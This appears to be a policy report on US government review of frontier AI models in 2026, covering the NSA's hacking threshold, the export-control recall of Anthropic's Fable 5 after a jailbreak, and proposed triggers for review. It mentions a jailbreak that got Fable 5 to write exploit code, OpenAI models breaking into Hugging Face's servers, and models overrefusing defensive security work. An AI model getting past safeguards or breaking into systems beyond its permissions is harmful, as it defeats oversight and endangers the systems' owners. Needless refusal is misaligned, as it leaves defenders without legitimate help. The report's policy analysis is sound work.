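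The halt was partial, as the July assessment of Kimi K3 shows, but the published work had become narrower. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, complained in August that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The administration's own AI plan had asked for such evaluations. He also asked why CAISI had removed documentation about its testing agreements with companies.

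By November the centre still had no permanent director. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics fear the White House could soften inconvenient findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

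### A civilian tester or the NSA?

The case for the NSA is that it has knowledge a civilian body doesn't. NSA staff know about unpublished flaws and about how foreign intelligence services attack American networks. They can use this knowledge in a test without revealing it, and they can use what a model finds to defend government systems. Even Senator Ted Budd, a Republican who objected to the pause on CAISI's reports, called the NSA's expertise "critical" in *CAISI Letter* (2026).

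Budd wanted the two bodies to work together. He argued that CAISI had earned the trust of the leading companies and that its published findings helped outside researchers, as well as businesses deciding whether a Chinese model was safe to use. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat and a sponsor of a frontier AI bill, told Nolan that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

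Trahan's argument is strongest when applied to the rules. The public doesn't need the NSA's test questions to judge whether 30 days is a sensible period, whether open models should be exempt or who should get early access. These policy choices affect companies and the public, and expertise in breaking into networks is little help in making them.

The argument is weaker for test results. Publishing a finding that a new American model could break into most corporate networks would show foreign intelligence services which weights to steal, perhaps before anyone had repaired the networks. Kimi K3 was an easier case because it was foreign, already online and well behind the best American models. Delaying publication would avoid much of this danger, since a result becomes less sensitive once the model is generally available and defenders have fixed the flaws it found. The pause on CAISI's reports,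 however, had no announced end date.

A civilian tester may not be independent or open, either. CAISI was weak even before the pause, with little money and a series of short-lived directors, and it stopped publishing when the White House told it to. If Congress wants a civilian body that can contradict the NSA, it will probably have to give that body powers and protections in law.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposes a middle course. It objects mainly that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside with the right expertise can catch a mistake. It suggests that the Pentagon bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess the evaluation standards. These centres have secure buildings and experience with AI and cybersecurity,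 and don't depend on AI developers for money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

This would be a good way to catch technical errors, and it would keep the test secret. It would do less to counter institutional bias. The research centres named in the proposal already have contracts with the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. An assessor might readily tell the agency that a task was badly designed but hesitate to say that the agency had set the threshold to suit its own needs. An extra assessor would also take time, which is scarce in a 30-day review.

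The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. This proposal is easier to support because published criteria would let a utility or a small software firm see whether it qualified, without revealing the customer lists or anything about the benchmark. They would also make favouritism easier to spot.

### What the threshold leaves out

The threshold in Executive Order 14409 covers only hacking. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, or help a government enrich uranium, would not become a covered frontier model for that reason. A model that reasoned far better than any before it would not qualify either, unless it was also good enough at hacking.

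The August framework's reported wording is broader than the order's, but it isn't good evidence that the government has added a second trigger. "State-of-the-art capabilities" sounds like a test of general ability, and "national security risks" could include biological or nuclear weapons. But the framework exists to carry out the order, whose only benchmark is for hacking, and companies reportedly did not get a clear definition of either phrase. The wording may simply describe the kind of model that tends to do well on the NSA's test.

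NSPM-11, the order's companion memorandum, doesn't require companies to submit models, and its public text sets no capability threshold. According to the Congressional Research Service, the help it offers companies in securing their data centres and models could include joint testing. Such testing might give officials contact with a model earlier than the order does.

No public document appears to have extended the order's threshold to CBRN weapons or general ability by early December 2026. Outsiders might not know if the NSA had changed the threshold. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned in June that a classified process gives the government some discretion to widen or narrow its review without notice or consultation. The order limits the benchmark to "advanced cyber capabilities" but leaves the NSA considerable room to decide what those are.

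## The export-control order against Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of a frontier model on 9 June 2026: Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of trusted partners. On 12 June US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to either version, including foreigners on its own staff. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both versions off for everyone. The Commerce Department let some organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and withdrew all the controls on 30 June.

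According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model underlying Mythos 5 and Fable 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 went to members of Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive security work. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers that block risky requests. If those safeguards failed badly, anyone with an account could use the model's full hacking abilities.

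Officials knew the launch was coming. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI, private testers and the company's own teams had spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release. Axios's source, also from the company's side, said only that officials had not objected.

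### The day of the order

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June about a jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards) that its researchers had found in Fable 5. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Axios also reports that at least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning.

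Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. they gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down, citing a "national security threat" that, according to an Anthropic source, they did not explain. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

### How an export rule became a recall

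Export controls normally restrict goods, software and technical information that leave the country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security usually sets them through published rules, but it can also use an "is-informed" letter to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for certain exports, without consulting the public first. The bureau has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

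The law can also treat a transfer inside the United States as an export. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national there is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. For example, if a company lets a Canadian engineer open a controlled file in San Francisco, the law treats the file as exported to Canada. US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign nationals under this rule.

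Lutnick's letter covered every destination and every foreign person, wherever they were, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could lawfully have kept serving Americans, but it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so the only safe way to comply was to stop serving everyone.

The recall therefore happened because Anthropic did not know its customers' nationalities. If it had already checked passports, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a British hospital lost access. If another developer built such checks in advance, a similar letter would not work as a recall.

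It is also doubtful that the law stretched this far. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, describes the two powers that Lutnick cited:

- A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before.
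- A regulation allows the bureau to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick used it to restrict access for people from every country.

It is unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the user receives answers while the weights stay on the company's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

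Commerce could argue that access gives away the technology indirectly, because a rival can train its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. The deemed-export rule leaves out finished programs, even though engineers can also work backwards from them, with difficulty, to the source code. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government and calls the legal framework plausible on its face. He thinks the weights fit the law best, and that some dangerous answers might count as controlled technology too. But a control on the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, including researchers it might need to fix the problem. The government needed one of the weaker arguments to justify cutting off ordinary foreign users.

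Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The department withdrew the controls a week later, and no court appears to have ruled on that claim.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, many less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the demonstration.

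Anthropic says it deliberately made Fable 5's classifiers stricter than necessary. They block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a dangerous one has to get through a wide safety margin. According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique got into that margin but didn't reach anything that only a Mythos-class model could do. Anthropic also said at the end of June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

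David Sacks, the administration's former AI chief, gave the fullest public defence of the government's position, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and had imposed the controls "reluctantly" when he refused. Sacks argued that a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon was serious almost by definition. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

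Anthropic's comparison strongly suggests that what Amazon's researchers obtained was not very dangerous. It is weaker evidence about what a more determined attacker could have obtained with the same technique, which officials had to worry about on 12 June. A short pause to find out would have been easy to defend. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI had been told to pause its public reports that month, so outsiders have only the company's summary. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents.

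Officials also worried that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere would get the models, a risk Lutnick's letter mentioned. According to Tom's Hardware, Semafor reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this suspicion when they discussed the Fable jailbreak, and that the company blocks access from inside China.

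Officials had already considered export controls in the weeks before that Friday because Anthropic had given a South Korean telecommunications company access to Mythos, according to *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026). They held off after Anthropic revoked the company's access.

The order is easier to understand if the government had secret evidence that a foreign intelligence service was gaining access. Even then, cutting off all of America's allies would be an odd response, and the known remedy, a better classifier, was aimed at the jailbreak rather than at such access.

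### The terms of return

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross joined them, and Lutnick held regular calls with the company. Access then returned in stages.

| From | Who could have access without a licence | What customers could use |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anyone Anthropic chose | Fable 5; Mythos 5 for selected partners |
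| 12 June | US citizens and permanent residents | Neither |
| 26 June | For Mythos 5, also foreign staff of Anthropic and of listed organisations | Mythos 5 for the listed organisations |
| 30 June | Anyone Anthropic chose | Mythos 5 for approved US organisations; Fable 5 from 1 July |

Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, came back before Fable 5. This makes sense if officials cared most about who was using the model, since they had a list of the organisations that would get Mythos 5 but not for Fable 5. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

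To restore access to Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but causes more false alarms during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic also made promises, three of which Lutnick listed in the 30 June letter that Frenkel and Swanson describe. The company would look for and fix security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols and standards for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reconsider its decision if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed, a condition broad enough to cover almost anything.

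Anthropic's list is more specific. Before broadly releasing any model that "materially" advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, the company will give officials expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, with its own engineers on hand. It will also tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, share its threat intelligence before publishing it and set aside computing power for government research.

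This trigger is broader than the hacking threshold in Executive Order 14409, because it could include biology or nuclear weapons. But Anthropic decides what counts as a material advance, and a model it keeps for internal use would not be covered, since the promise applies before a broad release.

### No interagency review

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, testified at a House hearing in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review companies' export licence applications, but an is-informed letter does not require their formal agreement.

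The procedure thus placed the weakest checks on the most drastic decision. Commerce could impose the restriction without formal agreement from the departments that would normally help decide whether to grant an exception to it. Cairncross and other officials were involved informally, but no one outside Commerce had to examine the evidence and sign off.

Kessler denied that the order was based on a phone call and said it rested on the government's evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. It isn't public whether CAISI examined Amazon's report before or after Lutnick signed the letter. If it was after, the government restricted the model before testing its reason for doing so.

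Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had already asked about this on 18 June. Their twelve questions in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) included which evaluations the order was based on, whether other models had the same ability, and whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act sets out for identifying emerging technologies. Kessler's reported answer was about is-informed letters in general and didn't settle whether Commerce had followed that process.

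At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies. Some Republicans were uneasy too. Keith Self of Texas asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies more closely before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

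### What defenders lost

Security specialists objected because they had been using the models to find and repair flaws. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order, and nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Vinh Nguyen, a former AI officer at the NSA, and the cryptographer Bruce Schneier. Stamos told Axios that the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research".

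That overstates what the government did, since it left other American models alone. An official told Axios that the other models did not reach the bar Mythos had set. But a developer that saw a rival lose its best product over a minor jailbreak has good reason to tighten its own safeguards, and strict safeguards also block defenders. Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate the July break-in by OpenAI's models, because American ones refused too much of the work. Five Democratic senators gave this example in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026).

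The senators worried mainly that customers would stop relying on American models that might suddenly become unavailable. They noted that the share price of one Chinese AI company roughly doubled after the order, though this is weak evidence because share prices move for many reasons. Some European lawmakers shared the concern. They called the American power to shut off access a "kill switch" and wanted Europe to have its own AI (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

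### The request to OpenAI

Before OpenAI released the next powerful model, GPT-5.6, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked the company to limit it at first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model in advance. Lutnick discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June because he wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. He had not taken this precaution with the order against Anthropic twelve days earlier.

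A source told Axios that officials had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* reported that the strongest version had found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack in the software behind two major browsers. It had not produced a complete working attack on its own, however, so OpenAI judged that it fell below the "Critical" threshold for hacking in the company's safety policy.

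About 20 companies got access on 26 June. OpenAI sent the government names and received feedback on them, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). Quartz (2026) reported that Altman told staff that officials were approving customers one at a time. OpenAI said this sort of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, and the model came out the next day.

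This was a much better way to review a model. The limited preview lasted thirteen days, nobody lost a tool they already depended on, and OpenAI could plan around the delay. It is less clear how freely the company agreed. OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the order against Anthropic, and it described its participation as voluntary. But by the launch, it had seen that refusing a request to hold a model back could lead to such an order.

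### Who approves the partners

By July the government had reportedly gained a veto over the choice of trusted partners. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reports, citing CNBC's sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for the organisations in their early-access programmes. One source said the approvals would go through the Gold Eagle vulnerability clearinghouse. A White House official replied that participation was voluntary and that the government did not "provide approvals for AI releases".

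The government's own records support much of CNBC's account. The index from the Protect Democracy lawsuit shows that officials had been telling companies since late June which partners were cleared. The official's denial may be literally true, since clearing a partner differs from approving a release, but the difference is slight for an organisation waiting for access. Lutnick himself used the word "approve" when the controls ended, writing that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

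Officials have good reason to check the lists, because intelligence agencies may know that a foreign service has penetrated a company that looks harmless to Anthropic. But early access to the best hacking model is a commercial advantage, and officials could grant it as a favour. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a president gives one political party early access and refuses the other. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened, though secret lists would make it hard to detect.

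### Voluntary review with a threat behind it

At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked what would make the next AI company come forward if review was voluntary. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's process. His answer is hard to reconcile with purely voluntary review, because it means he might restrict a company's model if the company declines to take part.

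Some threat of this kind may be necessary. Without one, the most careless developer could ignore the process while careful ones lost time to it. Amodei himself had argued earlier in June that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment showed unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism.

Anthropic had given the government advance notice and let officials test the safeguards, but the model was still withdrawn three days after launch. Officials objected to how the company responded to a demand that day. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, calls the result an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. In September, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said of Anthropic, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side," according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). From this case, companies can't tell what level of risk will get a model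 withdrawn, only that they should stay on good terms with the Commerce Secretary.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was also bound to raise suspicion that the government was acting on a grudge. Sacks denied any connection, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls. A published standard would have let the government show that it was treating Anthropic like any other company.

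The uncertainty could also make the reviews less useful. Testers need companies to be frank about weaknesses, and Anthropic has promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly. If any such report might lead to a recall, a company has a reason to decide that a borderline finding isn't significant. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that could reduce this problem. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. But companies will still have reason to hold back unless officials agree to use the scale when deciding whether to restrict a model.

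A legal power to impose a short emergency pause would have suited the events of June better than export controls. Officials could have taken Fable 5 offline for a few days based on Amazon's report while CAISI compared the model's answers with those of other models. To keep it offline longer, they would have had to show Anthropic their evidence and let the company respond.

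## The proposal to review any model that beats its developer's best

The export controls of June 2026 named two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. They did not cover a stronger successor that only Anthropic's staff could use. Some reports suggested that such a model finished training later that month, and the America First Policy Institute cited them in July to support its proposal that companies disclose any model at least as good as their best.

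Most of the security agencies' reviews so far have begun with a suspected danger. If general ability triggered reviews instead, officials would examine a model first and then learn whether it was dangerous.

### Models known only to their developers

The institute's estimate that undisclosed models have a two-month lead is plausible, but the lead varies a lot. Buck, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, guesses that working at a leading company would be about as useful to him as seeing 2.5 months into the future. He includes knowledge of safety methods and office politics as well as of new models, so his figure doesn't measure the same lead. He also recalls that OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1 secret for ten months.

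Competition has since pushed companies to release models sooner. Buck expects this to last until one company gets far enough ahead to feel less pressure, and it might then keep its best models in-house for much longer. Restricted releases already lengthen the wait for ordinary users, who got Fable 5 three and a half months after Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview.

The institute sees four problems:

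- Officials may not know about a dangerous new ability that thousands of employees can already use. They know least about developers such as Safe Superintelligence, which has never released a model.
- A foreign state could steal an undisclosed model and get ahead of American defenders.
- Employees usually have unrestricted access to these models and could misuse them.
- Restrictions on named models don't cover newer ones, as in June.

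*Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article published in The Cipher Brief in about 2025, similarly warned that Chinese hackers might, through theft, come to know more about unreleased American models than American national security leaders did. If companies told the government about these models, officials could work out which company most needs help with its defences, though telling them wouldn't in itself make the models harder to steal.

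The argument about employees is weaker. The institute says that over half the researchers at top companies are foreign nationals, and it treats the Chinese nationals among them as a substantial threat. But nationality is poor evidence that any particular person is a threat, and a report to the NSA would not change who inside the company can use the model, while better access controls and logs would.

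The institute offers three ways to close the gap. The simplest relies on a clause in Executive Order 14409 that lets developers ask whether a model "under development" is covered. The agencies could interpret this clause as a request for access as soon as a model matches the company's best, though companies could still decline. Alternatively, the president could require leading companies to hand over models that exceed the NSA's threshold or are likely to, but the institute does not name a law that would let him do so. The third option is for companies to send regular reports, perhaps monthly, to the NSA, the Treasury, CAISI and other offices. These could include test scores, security weaknesses and the computing power devoted to undisclosed models. The reports would warn officials but would not give them a model to use in repairing their networks.

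### Why a hacking test is a poor measure of "best"

All three options depend on the order's classified hacking benchmark. The institute chose this benchmark because it wants a definite threshold that companies can't evade by argument. It would add similar tests for biological weapons and other dangers later. Until then, a company could keep quiet about a model that was far better at biology or AI research, as long as it was no better at hacking.

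Companies can't run a secret test themselves, so they would not know when a model had reached the threshold for review. They would have to let officials test every promising version, even though officials are supposed to get that access only after a model reaches the threshold. A public test could serve as a first screen if its results roughly matched those of the secret test.

"At or above" also leaves no margin for chance. Scores vary from run to run, so if a company retrained a model and got one exactly as good, the new version would equal or beat the old one about half the time. A workable rule needs a minimum gain larger than this variation.

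Comparing each model only with its developer's previous best would require a weak developer to report every improvement, even if its rivals had been further ahead for a year. Comparing each model with the best in the industry would avoid this, but no company knows how capable its rivals' unreleased models are. A reasonable compromise would be to require a report only if a model beats its developer's best and also comes close to the best public model.

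### Compute, scores and gains

Governments have three main kinds of trigger to choose from.

| Trigger | Example | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The 10²⁶-operation threshold of 2023 | A developer knows the figure before training starts | It misses improvements made after training |
| Absolute score | The NSA's hacking threshold; developers' CBRN thresholds | It can correspond to a particular harm | Eventually every leading model crosses it |
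| Gain over the current best | The institute's proposal | It keeps up with progress | A gain may have nothing to do with any harm |

Compute is the easiest to check, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* points out that giving a model more computing power to work on each problem can raise its effective ability far beyond what its training compute suggests. A fixed compute threshold also catches more models each year as training runs grow.

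An absolute score threshold is the best choice when officials know what they fear. Once all the leading models have passed it, it becomes less useful for deciding which model to examine first.

A trigger based on gains could let a series of small improvements escape review, as can happen with uplift tests that compare each model only with its predecessor. Each new model should therefore be compared with the last model that officials reviewed.

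### Time horizons

The best-known candidate for measuring general ability is METR's time horizon, although its tasks are mostly in software. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form, the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is h. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. A model with a horizon of ten hours therefore succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person ten hours, however long the model itself takes.

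*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models have reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

Time horizons suit a relative trigger better than an absolute one. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current pace, an error that large would make an absolute threshold trigger review more than four months early or late. But the estimated doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all the horizons by the same amount doesn't change the ratios between them.

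Errors that affect only one model don't cancel, and they are largest at the top of the range. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A successor would need an estimated horizon of 18 hours to show a 50% gain, which is well within the confidence interval for Opus 4.6. METR had few tasks that long, and for some of them it had only guessed how long a person would need.

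METR has since added longer tasks, but these are expensive. Having two specialists attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of skilled work. On the current trend, a developer whose best model has a horizon of 27 hours would reach 32 hours in less than a month.

It is also unclear whether equal percentage gains mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of human time, so this may be less of a problem for a trigger aimed at today's models.

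The choice of tasks matters at least as much. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 38 hours on a different set of machine-learning problems, and finds that horizons double every 4.8 months. That analysis used a language model's predictions of how long people would take to do the tasks. An absolute threshold of 24 hours would have triggered a review of the model on only one of the two sets of tasks.

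Both sets consist largely of work that a computer can check. METR's latest update added more open-ended tasks, on which models did worse. The models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Naam (2026) goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compares horizons extrapolated from test scores with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that the extrapolated horizons are 33 to 41 times longer at an 80% success rate. These figures are his conversions from another index rather than METR's measurements, so the exact ratios deserve caution. His criticism matters less for hacking than for research, because a hacker can try many times and usually knows at once whether an attack has worked, much as in the tests, while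 someone choosing a research direction may not find out for months whether it was a good choice.

### Composite indexes

A composite index combines many tests into one number, which makes it broader and harder to game than any single test. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, or about four months. That suggests the top score is rising by roughly 2 points a month.

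A percentage gain makes no sense on such a scale, because the zero point is arbitrary. A 50% improvement on GPT-5's score would mean a score of 225, which would take more than three years to reach at 2 points a month. The same rule applied to time horizons would trigger a review about every two months. A threshold based on the index would have to be a number of points, perhaps four to trigger reviews about as often.

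A one-point gain may not mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability works like a thermometer, where every degree is the same amount of heat. A small rise in a score might be a huge gain in practice, and a large rise might be a small one. Scores can still rank models fairly well, which is enough for a rule that covers any model better than the last one. Specifying how much better a model must be would require a scale with equal units, which nobody has yet.

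Narrow tests are also a problem. Epoch AI found faster recent progress on three measures, but all three focused on programming and mathematics. An index made up mostly of such tests might barely rise if a model became much better at planning laboratory work. A threshold for general ability would need to include tests of science, planning and judgment, even though people have to grade much of that work by hand.

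### How often a 50% trigger would fire

If horizons double every 3.6 months, the time needed for a 50% gain is 3.6 × log₂(1.5), or about 2.1 months. Each leading developer that kept up with the trend would set off the trigger between five and six times a year. The result depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Source | Time to a 50% gain | Reviews per developer per year |
|---|---|---|---|
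| 3.6 months | Kinniment and colleagues | 2.1 months | 5.7 |
| 4.8 months | *WeirdML Time Horizons* | 2.8 months | 4.3 |
| 6.5 months | METR's January estimate | 3.8 months | 3.2 |

The slowest figure, from METR (2026), probably understates the current pace because METR fitted a single trend to models going back to 2019.

At the fastest rate, five leading developers would trigger about 28 reviews a year. If each review took the full 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows, officials would have two or three under way at any time, and each developer would have a model under review for nearly half the year. Many of the about 40 evaluations that CAISI had reported by May 2026 were presumably much lighter than a 30-day review.

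Progress is less smooth than this. A company that trained one major model every four months would roughly double its horizon each time and set off the trigger only three times a year. But companies also produce intermediate versions, so the rule has to define what counts as a new model. Officials could also require a bigger gain before a review. A trigger set at a doubling would fire every 3.6 months, and one set at a tripling every 5.7 months.

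The institute's two-month lead is almost exactly the time between reviews under a 50% trigger. So by the time the public got a model, its developer would typically have another about to require a review.

### What a general trigger could catch

The main argument for a general trigger is that it could catch dangers nobody has thought to test for. OpenAI's o1, for example, improved on earlier models in reasoning rather than in a weapons-related skill. A general trigger would have given officials most of the ten months before o1's release to find out what else it could do.

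Internal models can also do harm without being released. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that they often have fewer safeguards than public versions and more freedom to act. An internal research system may be able to edit a company's code and start training runs, which a public chatbot can't. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July were in internal testing at the time.

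The other major reason is that a company can use its best model for AI research, building a better model and then using that one to build the next, without releasing any of them. Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the assessment's central estimate as about twice the earlier rate of progress, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and most of the increase probably due to AI.

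Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress down. But even a steady doubling of the pace would make a review timed to public release fall further and further behind the models the company already has.

METR's assessment also shows how little the public can learn about these models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because that evidence could help competitors. METR's regular time horizon estimates cover only public models, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Officials could receive the redacted evidence confidentially, which is a good reason to tell them about internal models even if nobody else finds out.

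However, a general trigger should not delay public release alone. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that delay makes matters worse unless the company also slows development and internal use, because it widens the gap between the models available to insiders and outsiders. A company that had to wait 30 days before a launch could use the model in that time to train its successor.

### Objections

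If a model is reviewed only because it beats its developer's best, reviewers don't know what to look for. A test that finds a working attack on a browser shows the developer and the browser's maker what to fix, but a finding that a model reasons 50% better than its predecessor doesn't identify anything to fix. Most of that improvement will go into ordinary work such as accounting or software. If officials held back every such model, they would delay a lot of useful products to find a few dangerous ones.

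This is a serious objection to using general ability to decide whether a company may release a model, but a less serious one to using it only to decide when to run specific tests. Officials could ask for a short report whenever a model beats its developer's best. Most reviews would end with that report, and officials would choose which models to examine more closely for abilities in hacking, biology or automated research.

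Companies could also game a general trigger quite easily. They could test a model with little computing power, put off testing until just before launch, or stop at a gain of 49%. The institute itself worries that companies would alter a model slightly, or say they didn't intend to release that version. The deeper difficulty, according to Kwon and Casper, is that it may be hard to say where one model ends and the next begins, because companies continually adjust internal systems and connect them to one another. Several models working together might be far more capable than any one of them alone.

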